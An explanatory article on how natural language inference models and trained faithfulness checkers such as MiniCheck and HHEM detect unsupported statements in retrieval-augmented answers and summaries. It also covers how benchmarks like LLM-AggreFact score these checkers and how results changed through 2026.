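# How reliably entailment models catch unfaithful answers in retrieval systems

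## How an entailment model checks a retrieved answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, and a language model answers a question using the passages found, called the retrieved context. This lets a general-purpose model answer from material that was not in its training data, such as a company's manuals or this week's news, and lets readers check the answer against the passages. The answer can still contain statements that the passages do not support, so many systems use a second model, the checker, to compare the answer with the retrieved context and flag unsupported statements. Most checkers are based on a task that language researchers have studied since the early 2000s and now call natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

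### Why answers depart from the documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. The system it describes joined a text generator to a search index of 21 million short Wikipedia passages. People can read and replace the index, but the generator can also draw on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer to a question, the system still produced it 11.8% of the time, while a program that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages. Others probably came from the weights, since the same generator, given no documents and only the opening words "The Sun", completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

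Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, and it is one for a reader who only wants the right answer. But it also means that the generator can write a sentence that no retrieved passage supports, and nothing on the page marks that sentence as unsupported.

The problem is worse when the retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that even the best models of the day often ignored such text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that the accuracy of three open models fell markedly when names in the passages were swapped for others of the same type, so that the passages contradicted the models' training. Accuracy also fell when irrelevant passages that resembled the question were added to the original ones. Sometimes the search doesn't find enough information to answer the question.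 The models in *Sufficient Context* (2024) often answered wrongly in that situation when they should have declined. Even with enough context, they were usually more likely to answer wrongly than to decline.

### What entailment means here

In logic, one statement entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. Language researchers use the word more loosely. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the task of recognising entailment in *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a contest that PASCAL, a European research network, held for programs built to do it. Under the standard definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats, a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true.

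One pair from the 2005 contest shows how much leeway this allows. The text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994, but the annotators still marked the pair as entailment because no ordinary reader would take the text that way. The PASCAL guidelines were strict, however, about hypotheses that are only partly supported. If any part of the hypothesis goes beyond the text, the pair does not count as entailment.

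In *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), the philosophers Korman, Mack and colleagues identify cases that the standard definition gets wrong. Someone who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer that they are reading something, but the sentence does not entail that. Under the revised definition, a text entails what a reader would be justified in inferring from the proposition it expresses. More important for checkers, the paper points out that "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" for any normal reader, although the reader has to know that Paris is in France. "Supported by the retrieved context" therefore means supported by the context together with common knowledge, and neither definition specifies how much knowledge counts as common.

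For training data, researchers turned the definition into three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise, the text that does the entailing:

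| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

A model trained on several hundred thousand such pairs takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. The probabilities add up to 1, and the one for the entailment label is the entailment score.

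### From passages to a verdict

To check an answer, a system first splits it into single statements, which is called claim decomposition. Simple systems split the answer at the ends of sentences, while more careful ones have a language model rewrite it as a list of facts. Under the strict PASCAL rule, one unsupported detail makes the whole hypothesis fail, and the result doesn't show which detail was at fault, so each claim needs to be checked separately. Each claim also has to be a full statement. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026), which tested small checkers on a laptop, found that its NLI model raised false alarms on bare answers such as "Queen Margrethe II" or "two", which assert nothing by themselves. The PASCAL annotators had avoided this problem by combining the question and answer into one statement, so that "Who is Ariel Sharon?" became the hypothesis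 "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister".

The system then pairs every claim with every passage and runs the model on each pair. Suppose a search about a town library returns two passages. Passage A gives 1931 as the year it opened, and passage B names Ines Tarrant as the designer of its reading room. The language model answers: "The library opened in 1931. Ines Tarrant designed its reading room. It holds about 40,000 books." With invented scores, the result might look like this:

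| Claim | Passage A | Passage B | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1931. | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Ines Tarrant designed its reading room. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The library holds about 40,000 books. | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Six scores now have to become one. Over passages the usual choice is the maximum, since one supporting passage is enough and the others may well be about something else. Over claims, systems take either the minimum or the average. If $e(p_i, h_j)$ is the entailment score of passage $i$ for claim $j$, and there are $n$ claims, the two rules are

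$$\min_j \max_i e(p_i, h_j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i e(p_i, h_j).$$

The minimum gives the library answer a score of 0.06, and the average gives it 0.66. In the last step, the checker flags the answer if its score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker flags the answer if it uses the minimum, but passes it, including the invented book count, if it uses the average.

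An average is more likely to hide an unsupported claim as answers get longer. If nine claims score 0.96 and one scores 0.06, the average is 0.87, which is above most thresholds. The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistakenly low score is enough to reject a faithful answer. If the model wrongly gives a low score to one supported claim in twenty, and these errors are independent, a faithful answer of ten claims has about a 40% chance of a false alarm. A system that reports on each claim separately avoids the choice between average and minimum, but someone still has to decide what to do with an answer that has one unsupported claim.

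Taking the maximum entailment score over passages fails when a claim needs evidence from two passages together, and it ignores disagreement between passages. Korman and colleagues note that "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" entails that some died, because a writer who knew that all had survived would have put it differently. If a second passage reported that everyone survived, a human reader would drop that inference. The checker would still take its maximum from the first passage and pass the claim that some died.

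### Why neutral counts as unfaithful

The book count in the library example is a neutral claim, because neither passage conflicts with it and it may be true. The checker still flags it because neither passage supports it. In a footnote to *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, an early study of summaries, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) explained that information missing from the document would be neutral in NLI terms but is an error in a summary, since the document should entail all of the summary's content. The same rule applies to retrieved answers, so an answer is unfaithful, or what many papers call a hallucination, if the retrieved context either contradicts it or does not contain it.

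Most checkers therefore use only the entailment score and ignore how the remaining probability divides between the other two labels. In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) tested a detector that used both entailment and contradiction probabilities, and found that removing the entailment probabilities hurt its performance about twice as much as removing the contradiction probabilities. They add that this may reflect their test data, which may contain more invented details than direct contradictions.

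A drawback of this rule is that people agree least on the neutral label. Bowman and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, and got 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. An example from *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) shows why. One annotator thought "I am a lacto-vegetarian" entails "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", while the others chose neutral. A checker has to separate entailment from everything else, and many of the cases that fall just short of entailment are debatable in this way.

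An answer is faithful if the retrieved context supports it, and factual if it is true. An answer can be factual but unfaithful, for example when it adds correct background that appears in none of the retrieved passages. It can also be faithful but not factual if it repeats a mistake from a passage.

### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a general NLI model trained on sentence pairs like the dog captions, which developers apply to answers without further training. Such models are small. The one Faujdar and Kadvani ran has 184 million parameters and checked about four answers a second on a laptop without a graphics processor. A faithfulness classifier can be just as small, but it is trained on documents paired with claims, each pair labeled for whether the document supports the claim.

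An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to make the same judgement. It can read all the passages and the whole answer at once, so it does not need to score pairs and take the maximum. Cherif (2026) writes in *HalluScan* that judges catch nuances that simpler methods miss, but need much more computation and may hallucinate too. In Cherif's benchmark of 600 responses from small open models, the judge method rated correct responses as more suspect than wrong ones. That is one trial on weak models' output, but it is a reason to check which judge and prompt were used before trusting the label. Developers also combine different kinds of checker. Goswami and Kurra trained a simple classifier on the scores of two unmodified general NLI models, together with counts of length and word overlap.

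### Counting the errors

Suppose people have read 200 answers and marked 40 of them as unfaithful. That share, 20%, is the base rate. A checker then goes through the same answers and flags 50:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Faithful | 20 | 140 | 160 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of unfaithful answers that the checker flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and is 67%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of faithful answers that pass. Here 140 of 160 pass, or 87.5%, so balanced accuracy is about 81%. Plain accuracy is 85%, but a checker that never flagged anything would get 80%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

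Unlike balanced accuracy, precision depends on the base rate. If the same checker is given 200 answers, of which only 8 are unfaithful, it catches 6 of those 8 and also flags 24 of the 192 faithful ones. Balanced accuracy is still 81%, but precision drops from 60% to 20%, so four in five flags are false. A checker that scores well on a benchmark where half the answers are unfaithful can therefore raise many false alarms in a system whose answers are mostly faithful.

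F1 can mislead in the other direction, because flagging every answer yields an F1 of 0.67 when half the answers are unfaithful. Faujdar and Kadvani found nearly this result on HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible wrong answers, replies and summaries. On the summaries, a word-similarity measure called BERTScore had the highest F1 of any method in their main comparison, 0.658, because it flagged nearly every summary.

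All these figures also depend on the threshold. Faujdar and Kadvani used separate labelled examples to choose the threshold that maximised recall minus the share of faithful answers flagged, which is equivalent to maximising balanced accuracy. Goswami and Kurra maximised F1 while requiring precision of at least 0.70, which gave thresholds between 0.38 and 0.42 depending on the task. To compare checkers without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a checker scores a random unfaithful answer as more suspect than a random faithful one (0.5 by chance).

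Surface cues in a benchmark can inflate a detector's score. On HaluEval's question-answering part, Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI model reached an AUC of 0.795. Plain word overlap with the source reached 0.817 when higher overlap was counted as a sign of a wrong answer, because ChatGPT's wrong answers shared more words with the passage than the right ones did. Goswami and Kurra report an F1 of 0.979 on the same part of the benchmark, against 0.725 for the plain NLI model. Their classifier was trained on HaluEval examples and used length and overlap among its inputs, so some of that lead probably comes from surface cues that a real system's answers would not have.

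### From sentence pairs to whole documents

NLI models were first used for this kind of check in summarisation, where the question is also whether the source supports the generated text. Falke and colleagues had a summariser produce several candidate summaries of each news article and used an NLI model to pick one. They already scored summaries by the second rule given above, taking the maximum over source sentences and the average over summary sentences. On a validation set, the summariser's own first choice was wrong 42.1% of the time. The best of five NLI models, built on the language model BERT, reduced this to 28.0%, and two of the others made it worse. For the final test they had only a weaker model available, and the share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%. The test used 100 summaries, so a difference of three is too small to show that the model did harm, but the result gave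 no sign that it helped.

The models' failures were often easy for a person to spot. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. According to a candidate summary, the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave that sentence an entailment score of at least 0.96, probably because nearly all of its words appear in the article.

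Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used the whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. A BERT model with standard NLI training got a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, barely above guessing. They pointed to the mismatch in length. Premises average 22 words in the data from Williams and colleagues and 14 in the data from Bowman and colleagues, while the articles in this test average 33 sentences. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) supports that explanation. A model with the same kind of training ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but not whole summaries, and results improved steadily as the premises in the training data got longer.

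Kryściński and colleagues responded by building FactCC, an early faithfulness classifier. They made unfaithful examples by using rules to swap names, numbers and pronouns in sentences from news articles, or to insert a "not". For faithful examples, they translated sentences from the articles into another language and back. FactCC reached 74% on their test.

The other response was to keep the general model and split the text into smaller pieces. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) opens with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. Given both texts whole, an NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When the same model compared one sentence pair at a time, the highest scores for the three summary sentences against any document sentence were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the low score correctly marking the last sentence as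 unsupported. Averaging these gives the summary a score of 0.67. A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of scores for each summary sentence, so that a single unusually high score counts for less. Across six datasets of human-labelled summaries, a whole-document NLI baseline had a balanced accuracy of 61.3%, the max-and-average version 72.1% and the trained version 74.4%. FactCC, which did well on its own test data, averaged 62.8%.

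Laban and colleagues' figures only partly support the usual conclusion that NLI improved because texts were split into sentence pairs. Better models and training data seem to have helped at least as much. With a model trained only on the Williams data, going from whole texts to sentence pairs raised the max-and-average score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, the score was 72.1% either way. Falke and colleagues had used the same formula two years earlier without success, and one of the older models from their study scored only 56.9% when Laban and colleagues tested it with that formula.

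Splitting the source document into chunks still helps small models. HaluEval's source documents for summaries have a median length of about 3,500 characters. Faujdar and Kadvani's model had an AUC of 0.567 with only the first 800 characters as the premise and 0.629 with the first 1,600. With 3,200, the AUC fell to 0.577 because the text exceeded the model's configured length. Scoring every summary sentence against every chunk of the document gave an AUC of 0.633 using the minimum score and 0.683 using the average, but required about twenty times as many model runs.

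## MiniCheck: general entailment models against checkers trained for the task

Cutting a document into chunks shortens the premises but doesn't simplify the claims. Language models write sentences that make several statements, and the evidence for one statement may be in two places in the document. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained small checkers for such sentences and assembled LLM-AggreFact to test them. Developers of checkers still use this benchmark in late 2026.

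### Several facts in one sentence

One example in the MiniCheck paper comes from an interview about airlines. A speaker named Lin predicts that some airlines will blame weather and labor problems as beyond their control. Another speaker, Trippler, answers that both are in the airlines' control, but then excuses the weather and presses only the point about labor. A language model summarised the exchange by saying that some airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. The summary contains four facts, two about what airlines argue and two about what experts dispute. Trippler does not dispute the weather, so one of the four is unsupported and the whole sentence fails. To find the error, a checker has to test every fact and read Trippler's remarks together.

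Ordinary NLI pairs, such as the dog captions, rarely require either skill, because comparing two short sentences once is usually enough to decide the label. FactCC was trained on whole articles, but Tang and colleagues argue that rule-made errors like its name swaps resemble the mistakes of older summarisers, and that newer language models make different ones. Real mistakes with human labels would be better training data, but they are expensive to collect, and most existing collections are used as test sets. The researchers therefore used two methods to generate most of the data with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

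### From a claim to a document

The claim-to-document method starts from about 400 Wikipedia sentences that cite a web article. According to one of them, more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 split this sentence into two facts, the number of people and the capacity. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that establish it only when combined. For the capacity, it wrote one sentence about a renovation that doubled the seating and another giving the earlier capacity as 1,500. GPT-4 then wrote a news-style paragraph that contains all four sentences but doesn't state the conclusions, as instructed.

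For unfaithful examples, GPT-4 wrote the paragraph again with one of the four sentences left out. If the renovation is missing, the reader learns only that the stadium once held 1,500, and nothing supports the figure of 3,000. The method also turns each fact, and each combination of facts, into a claim of its own. For the stadium, the labels come out like this:

| Paragraph | Whole claim | Over 5,000 people staying there | Capacity of 3,000 |
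|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the renovation | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the size of the caravan | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Without the earlier capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

All four paragraphs share much of their vocabulary with the claim, but only two of them support the capacity. Word overlap and the claim's wording therefore do little to help a model predict these labels. The method also produces many examples from few sentences. A claim with two facts yields one complete paragraph, four shortened ones and three possible claims, and pairing each paragraph with each claim gives up to 15 examples. A claim with three facts gives up to 49.

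Removing a sentence from a paragraph does not always remove the support for a fact, because the other sentences may contain the same information. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to check whether each shortened paragraph still supported the fact, and discarded the 53% that did.

### From a document to a claim

GPT-4's paragraphs do not read quite like real documents, so the document-to-claim method starts from about 300 news articles. The researchers cut each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarised each chunk in a sentence of at most 15 words. They assumed that these summaries were faithful, since language models rarely make mistakes on such short texts. They then deleted the chunk's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judged again which facts in the summary the remaining text supported. A claim that combines several facts was labelled "supported" only if the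 text supported all of them.

They also paired each summary with the other two chunks of its article. One article is about the cost of the Hollywood strikes to cinemas, and the summary of its middle chunk puts the possible loss at $500 million. The opening chunk supports that summary too, because it estimates the loss at $400 million to $600 million. The last chunk is about the same strikes and many of the same films but doesn't support the summary.

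The labels in the document-to-claim method depend directly on GPT-4's judgement, while those in the claim-to-document method follow mostly from how the paragraph was built. The quality of the labels was similar. Three of the researchers labelled 40 examples of each kind without seeing the existing labels, then settled their disagreements. The training labels matched their final answers 80% of the time for claim-to-document and 78% for document-to-claim. The researchers' individual labels matched 85% and 88% of the time, so many of the mismatches were debatable cases. In one such case, the claim was that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the paragraph mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

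Each method yielded about 7,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of sentence pairs that fooled existing models. They trained three models. The best, MiniCheck-FT5, builds on Google's Flan-T5 and has 770 million parameters.

MiniCheck also tested a simpler way to make training data, in which GPT-4 wrote an article that supported a claim and then altered it, or inserted an error into a summary. Models trained on this data did not learn to check several facts across several sentences, and one did worse than guessing on held-out claim-to-document examples. GPT-4 wrote the text in both cases, so the more careful construction evidently mattered.

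### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

LLM-AggreFact originally combined ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. Four contain summaries. AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum cover news articles, and two datasets from TofuEval cover broadcast interviews and city council meetings. ClaimVerify, LFQA and ExpertQA contain sentences from long answers to questions, many of them written from retrieved documents. FactCheck-GPT contains single facts from language models' answers, and REVEAL contains steps from their reasoning, which annotators compared with Wikipedia paragraphs. WiCE contains human-written sentences from Wikipedia, paired with the pages they cite.

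The researchers left out HaluEval because its errors are deliberate, and they wanted mistakes that models make unprompted. The benchmark counts a claim as unsupported if annotators had given it a middle label such as "partially supported". Some items are mislabelled.

*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that LLM-AggreFact's maintainers added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, after publication. It supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims, but the overall score is a plain average of the eleven balanced accuracies, so RAGTruth has the same weight as WiCE, which has 358 claims. Small datasets can therefore move the average. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more raises a checker's score on that dataset by almost a point.

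### Scores in 2024

The table gives results on the original ten datasets. Tang and colleagues used the midpoint of a checker's score range as the threshold for every dataset, because they wanted checkers that work on new material without adjustment. The tuned scores use a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen using other labelled examples. The cost is for the whole test set of about 13,000 claims.

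| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Tuned | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | 62.9% | $7.39 |
| FT5-ANLI-L | 770 million | 163,000 | 61.4% | – | $0.24 |
| SummaC-ZS | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9% | 70.4% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | 72.2% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | 75.1% | $0.24 |
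| GPT-4 | not public | not public | 75.3% | – | $107 |

T5-NLI-Mixed and FT5-ANLI-L are general NLI models, and SummaC-ZS is the max-and-average method from Laban and colleagues, here applied to paragraphs. The fairest comparison is between FT5-ANLI-L and MiniCheck-FT5, which start from the same Flan-T5 model. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 13.3 points higher with about a fifth as much training data. When Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck-FT5 on the 21,000 ANLI examples alone, it scored 59.9%. Adding only the claim-to-document data raised the score to 71.5%, and adding only the document-to-claim data raised it to 72.7%, so either method alone brings most of the gain.

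AlignScore, which Yuheng Zha and colleagues published in 2023, falls between the general models and MiniCheck. It was trained on NLI pairs but also on question answering, fact verification, summarisation and other tasks. Like SummaC-ZS, it keeps the highest score for each sentence, but it compares the sentence with chunks of the source about 350 words long. Tang and colleagues trained AlignScore's model further on their 14,000 synthetic examples, equal to less than 0.3% of its original training data, and its score rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

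Some of MiniCheck's advantage comes from testing the checkers at a fixed threshold of 0.5. With tuned thresholds, the version of SummaC with a small trained layer rises from 62.1% to 71.3%, while MiniCheck-FT5 gains only 0.4 points and its lead over AlignScore shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.9. A checker that works without tuning helps developers who have no labelled examples, but those with a few hundred could get much of the same improvement by tuning an older checker's threshold.

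Scores also varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck-FT5 scored 86.2% on REVEAL, where the documents average about 100 words and the claims 11, but only 59.0% on ExpertQA. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA, and no checker in the comparison passed 60%. Document length alone doesn't explain these low scores, because GPT-4 reached 80.4% on WiCE, whose documents are more than three times as long as ExpertQA's. Debatable labels are probably part of the reason, since such different models all scored below 60%.

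### What a check costs

GPT-4 cost about 446 times as much as MiniCheck-FT5 for nearly the same accuracy. The difference matters because one answer can need many checks. In one set of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each contained 26 to 41 facts, so comparing every fact with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers warn that verifying an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

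The cost ratio between GPT-4 and MiniCheck-FT5 depends on how people use them. The $0.24 for MiniCheck-FT5 covers 18 minutes on a rented graphics processor at full load, and a service with few users would also pay for idle hours. GPT-4 gets cheaper when one request covers several claims. On the two sets of dialogue summaries, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge all the sentences of a summary at once, which cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with about the same accuracy. Most of that saving disappears when each sentence has its own retrieved passages.

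### Whether splitting claims helps

Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from claim decomposition, which should help most with sentences that contain several facts. They split each claim into its facts, usually two to four, and passed the claim only if the checker accepted all of them. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points while its cost doubled to $212. AlignScore gained 1.1 points and SummaC-ZS 1.2, but MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4. Splitting helps little if a checker already tests all the facts in a sentence, and it adds a risk of false alarms.

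Nearly all of AlignScore's gain came from AggreFact-CNN, where it rose from 52.4% to 65.6%. Claims in that dataset are whole summaries of several sentences, averaging 58 words, compared with averages of 11 to 29 in the other datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a similar pattern for a system they sell, which splits claims and has several models check the parts. It scored 76.5% on AggreFact-CNN, while one of its component models, judging each claim whole, scored 67.1%. Of the 15 claims that only the full system got right, they attribute eight to reading the summary one sentence at a time. On WiCE, the system scored 3.9 points lower than the same component model. It accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with the component's 88%, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or required support for a trivial detail. The system differs from its components in other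 ways too, so splitting is only part of the explanation.

Decomposition brings small gains in newer checkers. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, removed the splitting step from a checker based on the open model Qwen3. Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact fell by 1.0 point with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.3 points with the 30-billion-parameter model. Splitting and checking in a single prompt did worse than not splitting. For one-sentence claims, then, decomposition adds perhaps a point of accuracy but requires several times as many checks. It is more useful for long claims and for showing a reader which statement failed.

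A sentence in an answer may also depend on earlier ones, as when it opens with "It". Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite such claims to stand alone, but no checker improved. In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) made a harder test using only sentences that need earlier context. On sentences about council meetings, a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 71.6%. Their 8-billion-parameter checker, which also receives the preceding sentences, reached 92.2%. A version trained and tested without those sentences still reached 88.6%, so most of the gap has another cause. One possible cause is that the same labelling procedure, based on agreement among large language models, produced both the test and part of the checker's training data.

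### Newer small checkers and models that reason

Including RAGTruth changes the averages slightly. Ye and colleagues report that MiniCheck-FT5 averages 75.0% across all eleven datasets and GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, averages 75.9%. FactCG, a 2025 checker with about 400 million parameters, scores 75.6%. It was trained on claims that take several steps of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model that Yin and colleagues tested is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Bespoke Labs released in 2024. It was trained on synthetic data written by Llama 3.1, a much larger open model, and scores 77.4%.

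Several checkers from 2026 write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained one with 1 billion parameters, *ThinknCheck*, and report 78.1%. An otherwise identical model that gave only the verdict scored 57.5%. That comparison probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, since MiniCheck-FT5 is smaller, gives no reasons and still reaches 75.0%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the verdict-only model scored 21.7%, which is so far below chance that something may have gone wrong in its training or in the reading of its output. Rao and colleagues also report exactly 50.0% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on SciFact, where Yin and colleagues measured 89.3%. ThinknCheck also had the advantage of training on LLM-AggreFact's development examples, which come from the same datasets as the test examples.

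Other experiments found much smaller effects. Yin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter checker averaged 76.5% when trained with written reasoning and 76.2% when trained without it, across LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. Ye and colleagues had their model follow a fixed sequence of steps, in which it looks for a fact's subject and object in the document, checks their descriptions and the relation between them, and then considers whether anything left over follows by inference. These steps added 2.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 30-billion one, which reached 76.3%. When the larger model used its open-ended "thinking" mode, it produced more than five times as much text and scored 74.5%.

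### The leaderboard in November 2026

The top five models on the leaderboard are now what their makers call decision models, which take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer, without writing any text. When Hobbs and Hinson read the scores on 15 November 2026, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef with 79.0%, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev with 78.7% each, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra with 78.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's own system also scored 79.5%, with a 95% interval from 78.5% to 80.5%. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives Jev 78.6%, with a range of similar width. These ranges are wider than the gaps between the top five scores, so the order of the five means little. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have been trained on them.

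The best checker has gained 4.5 points on MiniCheck-FT5 in two and a half years, and the gain is uneven:

| Dataset | MiniCheck-FT5 (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 72.2 | 87.1 | +14.9 |
| RAGTruth | 78.0 | 90.5 | +12.5 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.7 | 80.2 | +5.5 |
| TofuEval, council meetings | 77.3 | 82.4 | +5.1 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 74.3 | 78.6 | +4.3 |
| LFQA | 85.2 | 89.0 | +3.8 |
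| REVEAL | 86.2 | 89.0 | +2.8 |
| ExpertQA | 59.0 | 60.4 | +1.4 |
| ClaimVerify | 74.6 | 75.9 | +1.3 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 73.6 | 73.3 | −0.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 69.9 | 67.6 | −2.3 |

WiCE and RAGTruth account for more than half of the improvement. Yin and colleagues used RAGTruth's training examples for their checker, so familiarity with the dataset may explain some of the gain there. The leading model is also about 35 times the size of MiniCheck-FT5. Progress has been slower among models that run on modest hardware. Bespoke Labs' 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 scores 77.8%, only 0.4 points above the company's 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

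LLM judges have improved by a similar amount. Hobbs and Hinson tested an unnamed current frontier model on 2,992 of the benchmark's claims, and it scored 79.6%. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) tested models on FRANK, a separate set of labelled summaries. GPT-4o scored 74.4%, GPT-5 scored 76.5%, and their own 8-billion-parameter checker scored 77.2%.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact and found no significant difference in accuracy, although GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. The two gave different verdicts on 15.2% of the claims, and Jev was right in 41 of those cases and GPT-6 Astra in 34. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Hobbs and Hinson found the same tendency to accept unsupported claims in the two decision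 models inside their system, which they also leave unnamed. Each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about two-thirds of unsupported ones, while the frontier model managed roughly 80% on both.

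## HHEM and FaithBench: a checker used to rank language models

People also use checkers to compare the models that write the answers. Since 2023 the company Vectara has published a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain something the source document does not support. Vectara's own faithfulness classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), checks the summaries without human review. Vectara named it after Simon Hughes, who led its development and died in November 2023, according to the company's guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

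### The leaderboard, old and new

A language model is given each article in the test and told to summarise it using only that text. HHEM then compares the summary with the article and returns a score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries below that threshold. When a model refuses to summarise an article, Vectara leaves the refusal out of the rate. Because a model could lower its rate by refusing the hard articles, the leaderboard also lists how many articles each model summarised.

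The original test had about 1,000 mostly short articles from sources such as news sites and Wikipedia. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the median length was about 217 words and that a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer. By August 2025, the leading models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of around 1%, including Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo at 0.9%. A gap of 0.2 points between two such models is a difference of about two summaries.

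Vectara replaced the test in late 2025, partly because the best models had become hard to tell apart. The new one has more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and about half are technically dense, like the manual for a video processor. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new test. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

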